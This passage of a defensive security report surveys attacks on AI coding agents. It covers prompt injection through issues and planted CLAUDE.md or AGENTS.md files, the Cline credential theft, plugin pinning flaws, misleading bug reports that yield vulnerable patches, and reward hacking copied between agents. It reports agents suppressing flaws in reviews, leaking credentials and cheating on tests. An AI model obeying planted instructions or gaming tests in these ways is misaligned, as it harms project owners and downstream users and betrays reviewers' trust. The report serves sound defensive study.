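OpenClaw accounts for 22 of the 31 successful attacks. Without it, the success rate falls to 9 of 65, or about 14%. Three agents stopped every attack. In 40 of the 58 failed attacks, the records show that a control blocked the operation. The other 18 may have failed by chance.

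In nine of the 31 successful attacks, the rules covered the action but the software never checked them. Kimi Code CLI, for instance, accepted the user's rules against certain tools but did not load them when it started. In the other 22, the rules did not cover the action. OpenClaw required approval for commands but not for reading or writing files. Hermes Agent blocked its command tool, but its file-search tool ran its own commands without asking for permission. Checking the operation itself, instead of the tool that requests it, would fix this last problem.

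The test therefore measured whether the software asked for permission when it should have, and every request was refused. Real users also approve requests, and sometimes the request misleads them. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes an attack that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants, in which a harmless-looking file in the project is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere. Claude Code identified the link's true target, its own settings file, in its reasoning, but asked the user only about editing "project settings.json".

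Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. But a user can't meaningfully approve an edit if the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz published its findings, and since version 2.1.173, Claude Code has followed the link to find the real target.

In 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft both declined reports about the browsers built into their coding tools, citing the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which had filed the reports, objected that the tools are unusable on an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), which quotes him, gives no figures for this, and "everyone" is surely too strong. Still, a user who trusts a folder in order to start work has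 hardly agreed to every instruction in it.

### Plugins that changed after review

An alternative to asking the user each time is to review an add-on once and keep using that version. Marketplaces for agent add-ons, called plugins, do this by pinning. They record the reviewed version's hash, a 40-character code that identifies one exact snapshot of the files, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

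In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Git, which stores the versions, lets people name branches, or lines of development. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that a branch name can look exactly like a hash, and that Git then chooses the branch over the reviewed version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply malicious code while the agent reported a normal installation. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

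Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the malicious code could automatically reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

The fix is to compare the hash of the installed files with the pinned one and stop if they differ. The makers responded as follows, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026):

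| Agent | Response by September 18, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and directed users to Antigravity |

Microsoft's GitHub replied that its platform forbids names that imitate hashes. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. The rule protects plugins stored on GitHub, but Bitbucket and privately run servers allow such names, so only a check in the agent protects plugins from every host.

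The same rule makes the danger smaller than AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" suggests, because the attack on three of the four products needed a plugin stored somewhere other than GitHub. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says its customers were safe. It also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because the NVIDIA team had reported an attack through a package a year earlier. The missing check was still a serious mistake, because it affected careful users who had relied on a review.

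### Harmful code that reviewers never receive

Even a working pin guarantees only that the reviewed files haven't changed. On June 25, 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI products, demonstrated an attack in which those files contain no malicious code. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes a repository with ordinary-looking setup notes, which Claude Code follows when a user asks it to get the project running. After a routine error, the agent runs a setup script that fetches a command from the internet and executes it, giving the attacker control of the computer.

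The command is never in the repository. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* concludes that scanners, human reviewers and the agent therefore cannot see it. They can still see that the script runs something fetched from outside, and a careful reviewer could object to that, but legitimate setup scripts often download and run software too. The attacker can also leave a harmless command in place during the review and replace it afterwards, without changing any file the reviewer approved.

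## Public issues and pull requests that reach agents in the build system

Most of the attacks in the previous section required a developer to install something or open a project first. Many projects now also run agents in their build system, where a stranger can start one by posting a message. In the web shop, one agent might sort incoming bug reports and another might review proposed changes, while an automated job publishes a new version every night, all without a developer at a computer.

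### Why a stranger's issue can start a job

Continuous integration means automatically building and testing a program whenever somebody changes it. Many projects also automate the release. On GitHub, owners do this by writing workflows, files that list the jobs to run and the events that start them. Each job runs on a temporary computer and can hold credentials, such as a token for changing the project or a password for publishing it.

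A code change, a set time of day or a new issue can start a job in the build system. Anyone with a free account can post an issue on a public project, and the job it starts runs with permissions chosen by the project's owner. This is fairly safe if the job only posts a thank-you note, because the person who posted the issue can't change what the job does. If the job runs an agent, that person can influence what it does, because the agent bases its actions partly on the text of the issue.

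GitHub is more careful with code from outsiders. When an outsider proposes a change, the ordinary trigger starts the job without the project's secrets, and a different trigger supplies them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second trigger is the natural choice for owners who want every outside contribution reviewed automatically. The review agent needs a key for its AI service, which is one of those secrets.

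### The unauthorized Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had about five million installs by its makers' count. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anthropic's ready-made component for such workflows normally runs only for people with write access to the project, but Cline let any GitHub user trigger it. The workflow also inserted each issue's title into Claude's instructions and let Claude run commands.

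The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could start with an issue title and end up with the credentials that Cline used for publishing. He tested the first step on his own copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran his command in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. The AI Incident Database quotes his later clarification that he did not openly test Cline's own project.

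Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times without getting a proper answer. He published his findings on February 9. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

By then, somebody had probably stolen the credentials. Khan had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3, with traces typical of an attack tool he had published. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The page Cline used to check the deletion showed no active tokens.

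On February 17 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23, so the altered one was current for about eight hours. Cline's extensions for code editors, which account for most of the danger Khan had warned about, were not affected.

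The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected is unknown, because build systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

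The harm seems to have been small. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Rizwan says that Cline delivered no malicious code to anyone, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious code. The database's label is the more accurate description of the install script, which put an agent on people's computers without their consent. OpenClaw also had the most failures of any agent in the study of skills described earlier, so installing it was risky.

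How the attack began is less certain than how it ended. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" but says he doesn't know whether the attacker used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used it but doesn't identify a malicious issue. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states as fact that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and then used prompt injection against Cline.

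The attacker used the token on February 17 but must have obtained it earlier, since Cline had removed the workflow on the day of Khan's disclosure. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) therefore can't be quite right that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. Prompt injection is the likely first step, but Cline has confirmed only the misuse of the token.

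### Six boundaries between the issue and the developer

The next table assumes the attacker took the path Khan described. That path depends on the cache, where jobs store downloaded packages to save time. The issue-sorting job and the nightly release job shared one cache, so an attacker who controlled the first job could leave altered files for the second.

| Boundary | Authority that passed on unchecked | Ordinary control that would have stopped it |
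|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | Any GitHub user could give the agent instructions | Run the agent only for project members or after a maintainer approves |
| Agent to shell | The agent could run any command in its job | Let it only read files and label issues |
| Issue-sorting job to release job | A job that read strangers' text could supply files to a job with publishing credentials | Build releases without the shared cache |
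| Nightly version to normal version | Credentials for test releases could also publish normal ones | Publish test releases under a separate name with separate credentials |
| Token to registry | Anyone holding the token could publish from anywhere | Accept releases only from the project's own release workflow |
| Registry to developer | The new version's install script ran on the developer's computer | Stay on a version that someone has checked, with install scripts turned off |

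Only the first two boundaries involve a language model. The nightly release job used no AI, but it was a confused deputy because it used its own credentials while running files from a job with far less authority. Snyk similarly describes the attack as a combination of well-understood weaknesses. Most of these controls are also older than AI agents, and any one of them could have stopped the attack or kept it from reaching normal releases.

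Cline had restricted the issue-sorting job's GitHub token so that it could edit issues but only read the code. Cline's audit found no unauthorized change to its source code. But the shared cache gave the attacker another way to reach the release. GitHub had made this route easier in November 2025, when it began to discard old cache entries as soon as the cache was full instead of once a day, so an attacker could replace them within minutes.

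Cline also told Khan that a maintainer had to approve normal releases. But the approval was a step in Cline's release workflow, and anyone with the token could bypass it by publishing directly to npm.

None of the review agents in earlier sections would have caught this attack, because the altered files never appeared in a pull request or in the source code. In the web shop, an attacker could similarly add the card-copying function to the published checkout page even if the coder, reviewer and tester all did their jobs properly.

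### How common the flaw is

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects for the weakness behind this incident. They call it agentic workflow injection (AWI), a flaw that lets text from an outsider reach a language model in a workflow and influence what the workflow does.

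All the workflows used actions (reusable components) that offer AI features. The researchers wrote a program that traces text from an issue, pull request or comment into a model's prompt, and from the model's answer into later commands. It found such a path in 881 workflows. In 362 of them, an effective check kept outsiders from starting the job. The researchers read the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. Of these flaws, 343 were new, and the rest were already publicly known but unfixed.

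The 3.7% applies only to projects that already use AI in their workflows. It may also be too low, because a sample of 400 warnings from other scanning tools contained 13 real flaws that the program missed.

An outsider's text can do damage in two ways. In 103 of the 496 workflows, it reached an agent that had tools. In 419, it could influence a model's answer that a later script used. Twenty-six workflows had both problems, including one in OpenAI's Codex project. In that workflow, Codex read each new issue and chose labels, and a second job applied them. An attacker could therefore try to misdirect Codex or make it return labels that the second job would apply without checking them.

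The possible harm from the 496 workflows ranges from a wrong label, which is a nuisance, to a stolen publishing token, which can affect thousands of people. Wang and colleagues found that 391 workflows could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and that 307 involved running shell commands or tools. These numbers don't show how many could lead to a stolen credential or a malicious release.

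Whether a workflow was exploitable depended heavily on which action it used. Each percentage below is the number of exploitable workflows that used an action divided by the total number that used it.

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share (%) | Can restrict who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Claude Code (base version) | 227 | 20 | 8.8 | No |
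| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7 | No |
| GitHub's AI inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4 | No |

The two actions with built-in restrictions have the lowest rates. People use the five actions for different jobs, so this isn't a fair test of the restrictions alone, but the pattern agrees with another of the study's results. Of the 362 workflows with an effective check, 335 relied at least partly on a restriction built into the action, and only 56 had a check the project's owner had written. Owners seem to keep a safe default much more often than they add their own check, though they can also switch the default off, as Cline's did.

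GitHub's AI inference action accounts for 79% of the exploitable workflows, even though it only returns text and gives the model no tools. Many of these flaws may have been copied from a shared template, since seven of the 26 cases in which maintainers responded were in different projects that used this action in a file called "summary.yml".

Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new flaws, choosing projects that had at least one GitHub star or had run the workflow successfully. They reported 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws, 28% of those reported, and OpenAI and Google acknowledged the other two. The researchers say the confirmed flaws affect projects with more than 130,000 stars in total, but over half of those stars belong to OpenAI's Codex project, where OpenAI only acknowledged the flaw.

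### Live attacks on review agents

The 496 cases come from a careful reading of workflow files, and nobody confirmed them by attacking the workflows. Isbarov and colleagues tested only five workflows, but they ran eleven attacks on them in real GitHub projects, which they created for the tests and then deleted. The workflows used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack worked on each company's agent.

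Running the attacks revealed obstacles that someone reading the files might miss. In one case, a failing test produced an error message with instructions for an agent that repaired failed builds. In all five runs, which the researchers started from the project owner's account, the agent followed the instructions and marked unreviewed code as an official release. When they tried again as an outsider, GitHub never started the job, and they dropped the attack from their results. Some of the 496 workflows might be safe for similar reasons.

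The most successful attacks used the instruction files discussed in the previous section, but didn't need a malicious package to write them. A stranger adds a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md to a pull request. The build job downloads the proposed version of the project for the agent to review, and the agent loads the stranger's file as if the project's owner had written it.

In one of these attacks, the pull request contained a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. According to the added file, another team was responsible for such code. Claude, the reviewer, followed the file and did not report the flaw, although it had done so when the file was absent. A stranger contributing to the web shop could use the same method to keep the reviewer from commenting on changes to the payment code. The other attack used the file to make the agent reveal a credential.

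The table shows how many attacks worked on each model when the instructions were in the text of an issue or pull request, and when they were in an added file.

| Model | Issue or pull request text | Added instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
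| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in an issue or pull request, but four of those six obeyed both instruction files. A model that refuses a stranger's message may therefore still obey a file from the same person. The harness presents the file as the owner's instructions, so the model has little basis for distinguishing it from a file the owner wrote. The harness could avoid the problem by loading instruction files only from the version of the project that the owner has already approved.

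Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both. Newer models may be safer, but two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Each attack was also run only five times, so one that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 43%, using the 95% Wilson interval. The result does not seem to depend on the exact wording. When the researchers rephrased each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times, every version in an instruction file worked and every version in a pull request description failed.

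Both instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other services that host projects, so the flaw isn't specific to GitHub either. On Hugging Face, the credential theft also worked from the pull request description.

These live attacks prove that the flaw is exploitable in certain setups, but not that those setups are common. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned the Claude Code action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini. These counts are not enough to show, as they conclude, that thousands of public projects use the configurations they studied, because a file can mention an action and still keep outsiders from starting it. To steal the project's Gemini key, they also had to switch Google's workflow to the trigger that supplies secrets.

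*IssueTrojanBench*, described earlier, measured how often agents act on a harmful issue, but not how many projects let a stranger's issue reach an agent with valuable credentials.

### Partial fixes and their cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine of the attacks, all of which worked without a defence. The simplest was a one-line setting that prevents GitHub's standard download step from leaving the job's token on disk. It blocked three attacks and disrupted none of five ordinary review tasks. When they also limited the agent's tools and removed text files such as CLAUDE.md from the download, only two attacks still worked, but one of the five tasks failed.

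One of the remaining attacks used the pull request description to persuade the reviewer to approve the change. The other used a very long pull request to make the agent do work that cost the owner about $1.11 each time. Reviewing only contributions from trusted people stopped both attacks, but an open project that does this loses automatic review of strangers' code, which most needs checking.

Letting the agent comment but not merge changes stopped none of the nine attacks as the researchers defined them. It did prevent the agent from adding bad code to the project on its own, but a maintainer would still see a misleading review and might merge the change because of it.

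Wang and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the number of an issue and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the untrusted text out of the owner's instructions, but the agent still reads it as the result of a tool call. They also recommend checking the model's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it. This check is a stronger protection where it applies, because a job that accepts only five labels can at worst apply the wrong one.

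### How Cline and the agent makers responded

By February 24, 2026, Cline had removed the shared cache from its release jobs and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its release workflow now gets a short-lived credential for each release, and every version comes with a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. Plate advised other maintainers to adopt this method and turn off publishing with traditional tokens. Otherwise, someone who stole an old token could still use it to publish.

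The agent makers have mostly responded by changing defaults and examples. Google's own sample workflow for sorting issues had the flaw, which is serious because other projects copy such samples. Wang and colleagues reported it, and Google had fixed it by May 2026, when their study appeared. By then OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in its labelling workflow. Later that year, after Novee's attack through AGENTS.md, OpenAI separated the stages of an automated workflow. Isbarov and colleagues reported their attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing them, and warn that any of the results may have changed since.

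Many smaller projects are hard to warn about security flaws. Of the 187 flaws that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in projects with no private channel for reporting them. Cline had a private channel, but Khan's report went unanswered there for 39 days.

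## Insecure code that agents copy without being told to

Most of the attacks described so far depended on text containing instructions for an agent. Agents can also spread a weakness without such instructions, because they imitate the code around them. Users normally want this, since a new page of the web shop should work like the existing ones. But if the existing order page shows any order to anyone who types in its number, the coder may write the invoice page with the same flaw.

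*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents the same task several times, changing only how secure the existing code was. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex on current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### The same task beside secure and insecure code

In the first experiment, three agents wrote the server part of a web application from a specification. The 96 tasks came from 24 applications in four programming frameworks. The project folder also held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. Each had a secure and an insecure version, and the agents' instructions mentioned neither version.

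A new application counted as a success only if it passed all its functional tests and withstood a set of prepared attacks. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a folder with no neighbours. The paper gives most of these values directly, and the rest follow from its averages.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
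|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |

The harm from insecure neighbours is small. With three attempts per task, the drop for Claude Opus 5 was 6 programs out of 288, which could easily be chance. Two further tests, in which the agents were told to follow the existing style, make the effect more convincing. It grew when the number of neighbours rose from one to five, and it mostly disappeared when the neighbours had only types of flaw that did not apply to the new application. The agents therefore seem to copy particular insecure patterns rather than become generally careless.

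The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They asked five agents to write the missing piece. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern and one in which it followed an insecure pattern.

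All five agents produced secure results less often beside insecure code, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The average gap in the first experiment was 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues think the two experiments differ because an agent must read the surrounding code to fill in a missing part of it, but can ignore a neighbouring application.

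Part of the 35.4-point gap may come from secure examples helping rather than insecure ones doing harm. The experiment had no version without similar code, so it can't separate the two effects. The researchers also selected tasks where copying could matter, choosing known flaws with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary programming work. The new code only had to compile and block one known attack, so some of the "secure" results may not have worked properly.

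### A missing bounds check

One task came from OpenSC, a program for using smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that works out the location of a new file on the card by appending a two-byte number to the location of the parent folder. The program stores the result in a fixed amount of memory. If the parent's location already fills that space, the two extra bytes overwrite memory used for something else, which can crash the program or give an attacker a way in. A bounds check prevents this by first making sure there is room.

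Another file in OpenSC does nearly the same job for a different type of card, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in both versions of the task. Sol included a bounds check in the new function when that file contained one. When the file had none, Sol omitted the check and the prepared attack worked. The task description didn't mention the check in either version.

The models may have seen the corrected code in training, because all the projects are public. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its runs, but the test computers had no network connection. With network access, it might have found the correct version and introduced fewer flaws.

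### Agents that recognise their own flaws

After the agents wrote vulnerable code, the researchers asked three of them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate branch of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed other code, which had a similar flaw. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

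The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did. A review step after the code is written could catch many copied flaws. However, Sun and colleagues asked the agents only about code already known to be vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly report flaws in sound code.

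Prompting changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. When the instructions asked the agents to follow the project's existing style, as the web shop's owner might well do in AGENTS.md, the gap in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote secure code when the nearby code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure.

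The warning about existing bugs also had a drawback. In the web application tasks, agents that received it benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They apparently relied less on all the existing code, not only the insecure parts.

### One insecure file from an attacker

Sun and colleagues expect deliberate planting of insecure code to exploit the same mechanism, but they did not test it, so any claim about what an attacker could achieve is an inference from their results.

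An attacker could contribute a useful page to the web shop, such as a list of past orders, and leave out the check on who is requesting it. The coder might then repeat the omission in the pages for invoices, returns and addresses. Deleting the original page would not repair the copies. If somebody noticed the flaw in the original, it would look like a common mistake.

The plan could fail at several points. A reviewer might reject the page, although even the best reviewer in the *PRWeaver* tests missed some deliberately malicious changes. The plan also requires somebody to ask for a similar feature later, and the coder to follow the attacker's example instead of a better one. A single insecure file among several secure ones might have much less influence, but nobody appears to have tested this. The danger is probably greatest in a new project, where the attacker's file may be the only example.

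Code editors that suggest a programmer's next change have a related weakness, because they draw on context that may be insecure. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) recommends documenting where this context comes from and letting users exclude untrusted sources. These measures wouldn't help once the owner has accepted the attacker's page, because the page is then part of the shop's own code.

### Patches that pass every test

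An attacker who can't contribute code may still be able to get an agent to write the first insecure file. Repair agents read a bug report and write a patch to fix the bug. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) rewrote real bug reports so that the agent would fix the bug but also add a vulnerability.

Their reports kept the description of the real bug and added false technical details, such as an invented error trace and an extra requirement. These details made an insecure function look like part of the repair. The function caused harm only when the program received a particular input, which the project's tests never supplied.

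The researchers tried this on 12 combinations of agent and model, using versions of Claude and Gemini that newer ones have since replaced. Of the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, 71 to 91% contained the vulnerability, meaning that a scanning tool flagged the function and other code called it. The 91% is for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the 300 bugs, so that figure comes from about 33 patches. The researchers triggered the flaw in 10 to 73% of the correct patches using a limited set of inputs written by hand, so the true share could be higher.

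In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with five types of vulnerability. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The team wrote 750 misleading reports for 150 bugs, keeping only reports that had already led an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro to add the vulnerability. They then gave the reports to three other models in mini-swe-agent. The last column below is the share of patches that both passed and were vulnerable, divided by the share that passed.

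| Model | Passed the tests (%) | Vulnerable, all patches (%) | Passed and vulnerable (%) | Vulnerable, among those that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 82.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1 | 76.3 | 48.5 | 75.7 |

For each model, the patches that passed were vulnerable almost exactly as often as patches in general. If $V$ means that a patch is vulnerable and $T$ that it passes the tests, then

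$$P(V \mid T) \approx P(V).$$

Knowing that a patch had passed therefore gave practically no information about whether it was safe.

A test runs the program with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Let $f$ be a safe version of the program, $f'$ a vulnerable one and $D$ the set of inputs in the tests. The tester cannot distinguish the two versions if

$$f'(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D,$$

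even though they behave differently for some other input $x^*$ that the attacker knows. In OpenSC, $x^*$ would be a location that is too long. A tester that writes its own tests could include such an input, but it would first have to think of the flaw. The function added in the Bowers experiment passed its tests for the same reason.

Agents can also write working but insecure code when no attacker is involved. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests in 93.01% of 186 tasks but the security tests in only 28.49%. Results improved in every setup when a separate tool attacked the changed code and sent any failure back to the agent for repair. According to *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025), a well-meaning developer can also write a bug report that leads an agent to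 a vulnerable patch.

Trad and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had worked on all three models. It produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests in 85.4% of cases. They suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The comparison can't support this, because these 206 reports were the ones that had proved most effective. But even if none of the other reports worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the attack's success rate over all 750 would still be about 23%.

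The earlier attack was much less successful when Trad and colleagues repeated it on their three models, with success rates of 18.8 to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues had refined their reports using feedback from agents' patches, which may have made the attack less effective on other models. Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five vulnerability types, which may explain part of the difference.

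### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

An agent may also copy a bad practice from a teammate's code when nobody planted it there and neither the user nor the teammate asks for it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with reward hacking, in which a model gets its code past the tests by interfering with them instead of solving the problem. The researchers trained small open models until they cheated regularly, then gave other agents some of those models' passing programs as references for new tasks. With ten references from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When GPT-5.5 could revise programs that had failed, however, it cheated in about a quarter of those cases. The references contained a file that changed how test results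 were reported, and the researchers think agents copied it readily because it resembled ordinary testing code. The small models had learned about the tricks from documents written for the experiment and were rewarded for any pass, so the study doesn't show how often such cheating begins in practice.

### Why looking for instructions is not enough

Given this evidence, a defence that only looks for instructions is not enough. A page with a missing check contains no instruction for a prompt-injection filter to detect. Labelling or restricting messages between agents, or deleting comments, would leave the insecure code in place. A model that refused every planted instruction could still copy the code without the check.

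Misleading bug reports contain a request that looks like a normal requirement. Chen and colleagues found that a filter for harmful text detected almost none of their reports. Having a model reword the reports lowered the share of vulnerable patches only slightly, from 80 to 76% for one agent and from 74 to 73% for another. The reworded reports presumably still contained the requirement.

Trad and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the bug report, the patch and a scanner's results, and asked it whether the repair was malicious. The model was right in 75.8% of cases. The scores are consistent with a test set in which about four in five cases were malicious, so flagging every case would have been slightly more accurate. They also imply that the model caught roughly 70% of the vulnerable patches, with few false alarms. In a sample of 600 attacks missed by this model and three others used as judges,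 the judge had mistaken the harmful part for an ordinary repair or feature in 359 cases and had looked for an open statement of malicious intent in another 161.

Ordinary scanners did worse, even though they examine the code and ignore the stated intent. Semgrep flagged 32 to 40% of the vulnerable patches that passed the tests, and Bandit flagged 10 to 13%. Both use fixed rules, which catch calls to well-known dangerous functions more easily than flaws that depend on context. For copied flaws, Sun and colleagues recommend repairing the existing code before giving agents new work. Their results support this, because agents also copied secure patterns when they found them.

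## Limits enforced outside the language models

A coding agent that reads text from strangers will sometimes be fooled, and neither scanners nor reviewers catch all the harmful code it then writes. Ordinary software can also limit the damage. A fooled agent can still request a harmful action, but the harness or the operating system blocks it.

Rules in a prompt can't enforce limits, because they only work if the model follows them. The rules in *SkillShield* lowered the success rate of harmful execution requests from 67.4% to 43.6% across six models. Adding more AI to catch the requests that still succeed has a similar weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% detection a failing grade in security, since an attacker will look for the 1% that goes undetected.

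### Where code runs

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses it has been given. The web shop's tester needs one because it runs code that nobody has checked. If the sandbox contains only invented card numbers and has no network connection, the card-copying function can run during a test without harming anyone.

The contents of a sandbox matter as much as how well it is sealed. Many agent teams already run in containers, a common type of sandbox. Triedman and colleagues showed that an attacker whose code runs inside a container can still steal the data the agents need for their work, which may include passwords, emails and logged-in web sessions.

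Network rules have a similar weakness. If a sandbox permits email, a fooled agent can email confidential data to an attacker without breaking any rule (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). The web shop could allow its coder to contact only the payment company's test service. This would stop the coder from sending data to a stranger's server, but not to an attacker who controls the payment service. Keeping real keys out of the coder's sandbox would protect them in both cases.

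### What each agent may do

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. If a whole team shares one set of permissions, the set has to include everything any member needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested separate permissions for each agent. Their system, CapScope, is an extension for the open-source coding agent Pi. It works in three steps:

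1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions the whole job will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as an upper limit.
2. When the orchestrator delegates a task, it requests permissions for the agent that will do it. The harness grants only those within the upper limit.
3. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made the call.

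In the web shop, the tester could run the payment tests but not edit files, while the coder could edit the checkout page. If an attacker planted an instruction in the test results to replace a security key in the shop's code, the harness would block the tester's edit.

The experiment used five small Python programs, each with one bug. An orchestrator coordinated three agents that ran the tests, repaired the code and checked the repair. The researchers planted a harmful instruction in one of five places: a README file, AGENTS.md, a skill, a code comment or the test output. The instruction was to run a program in the project or change a file. Either action could be normal in another job but was unnecessary here. All the agents used Qwen3.5-flash. Each row of the table covers 75 runs.

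| Permissions | Harmful action ran | Repairs completed | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 |
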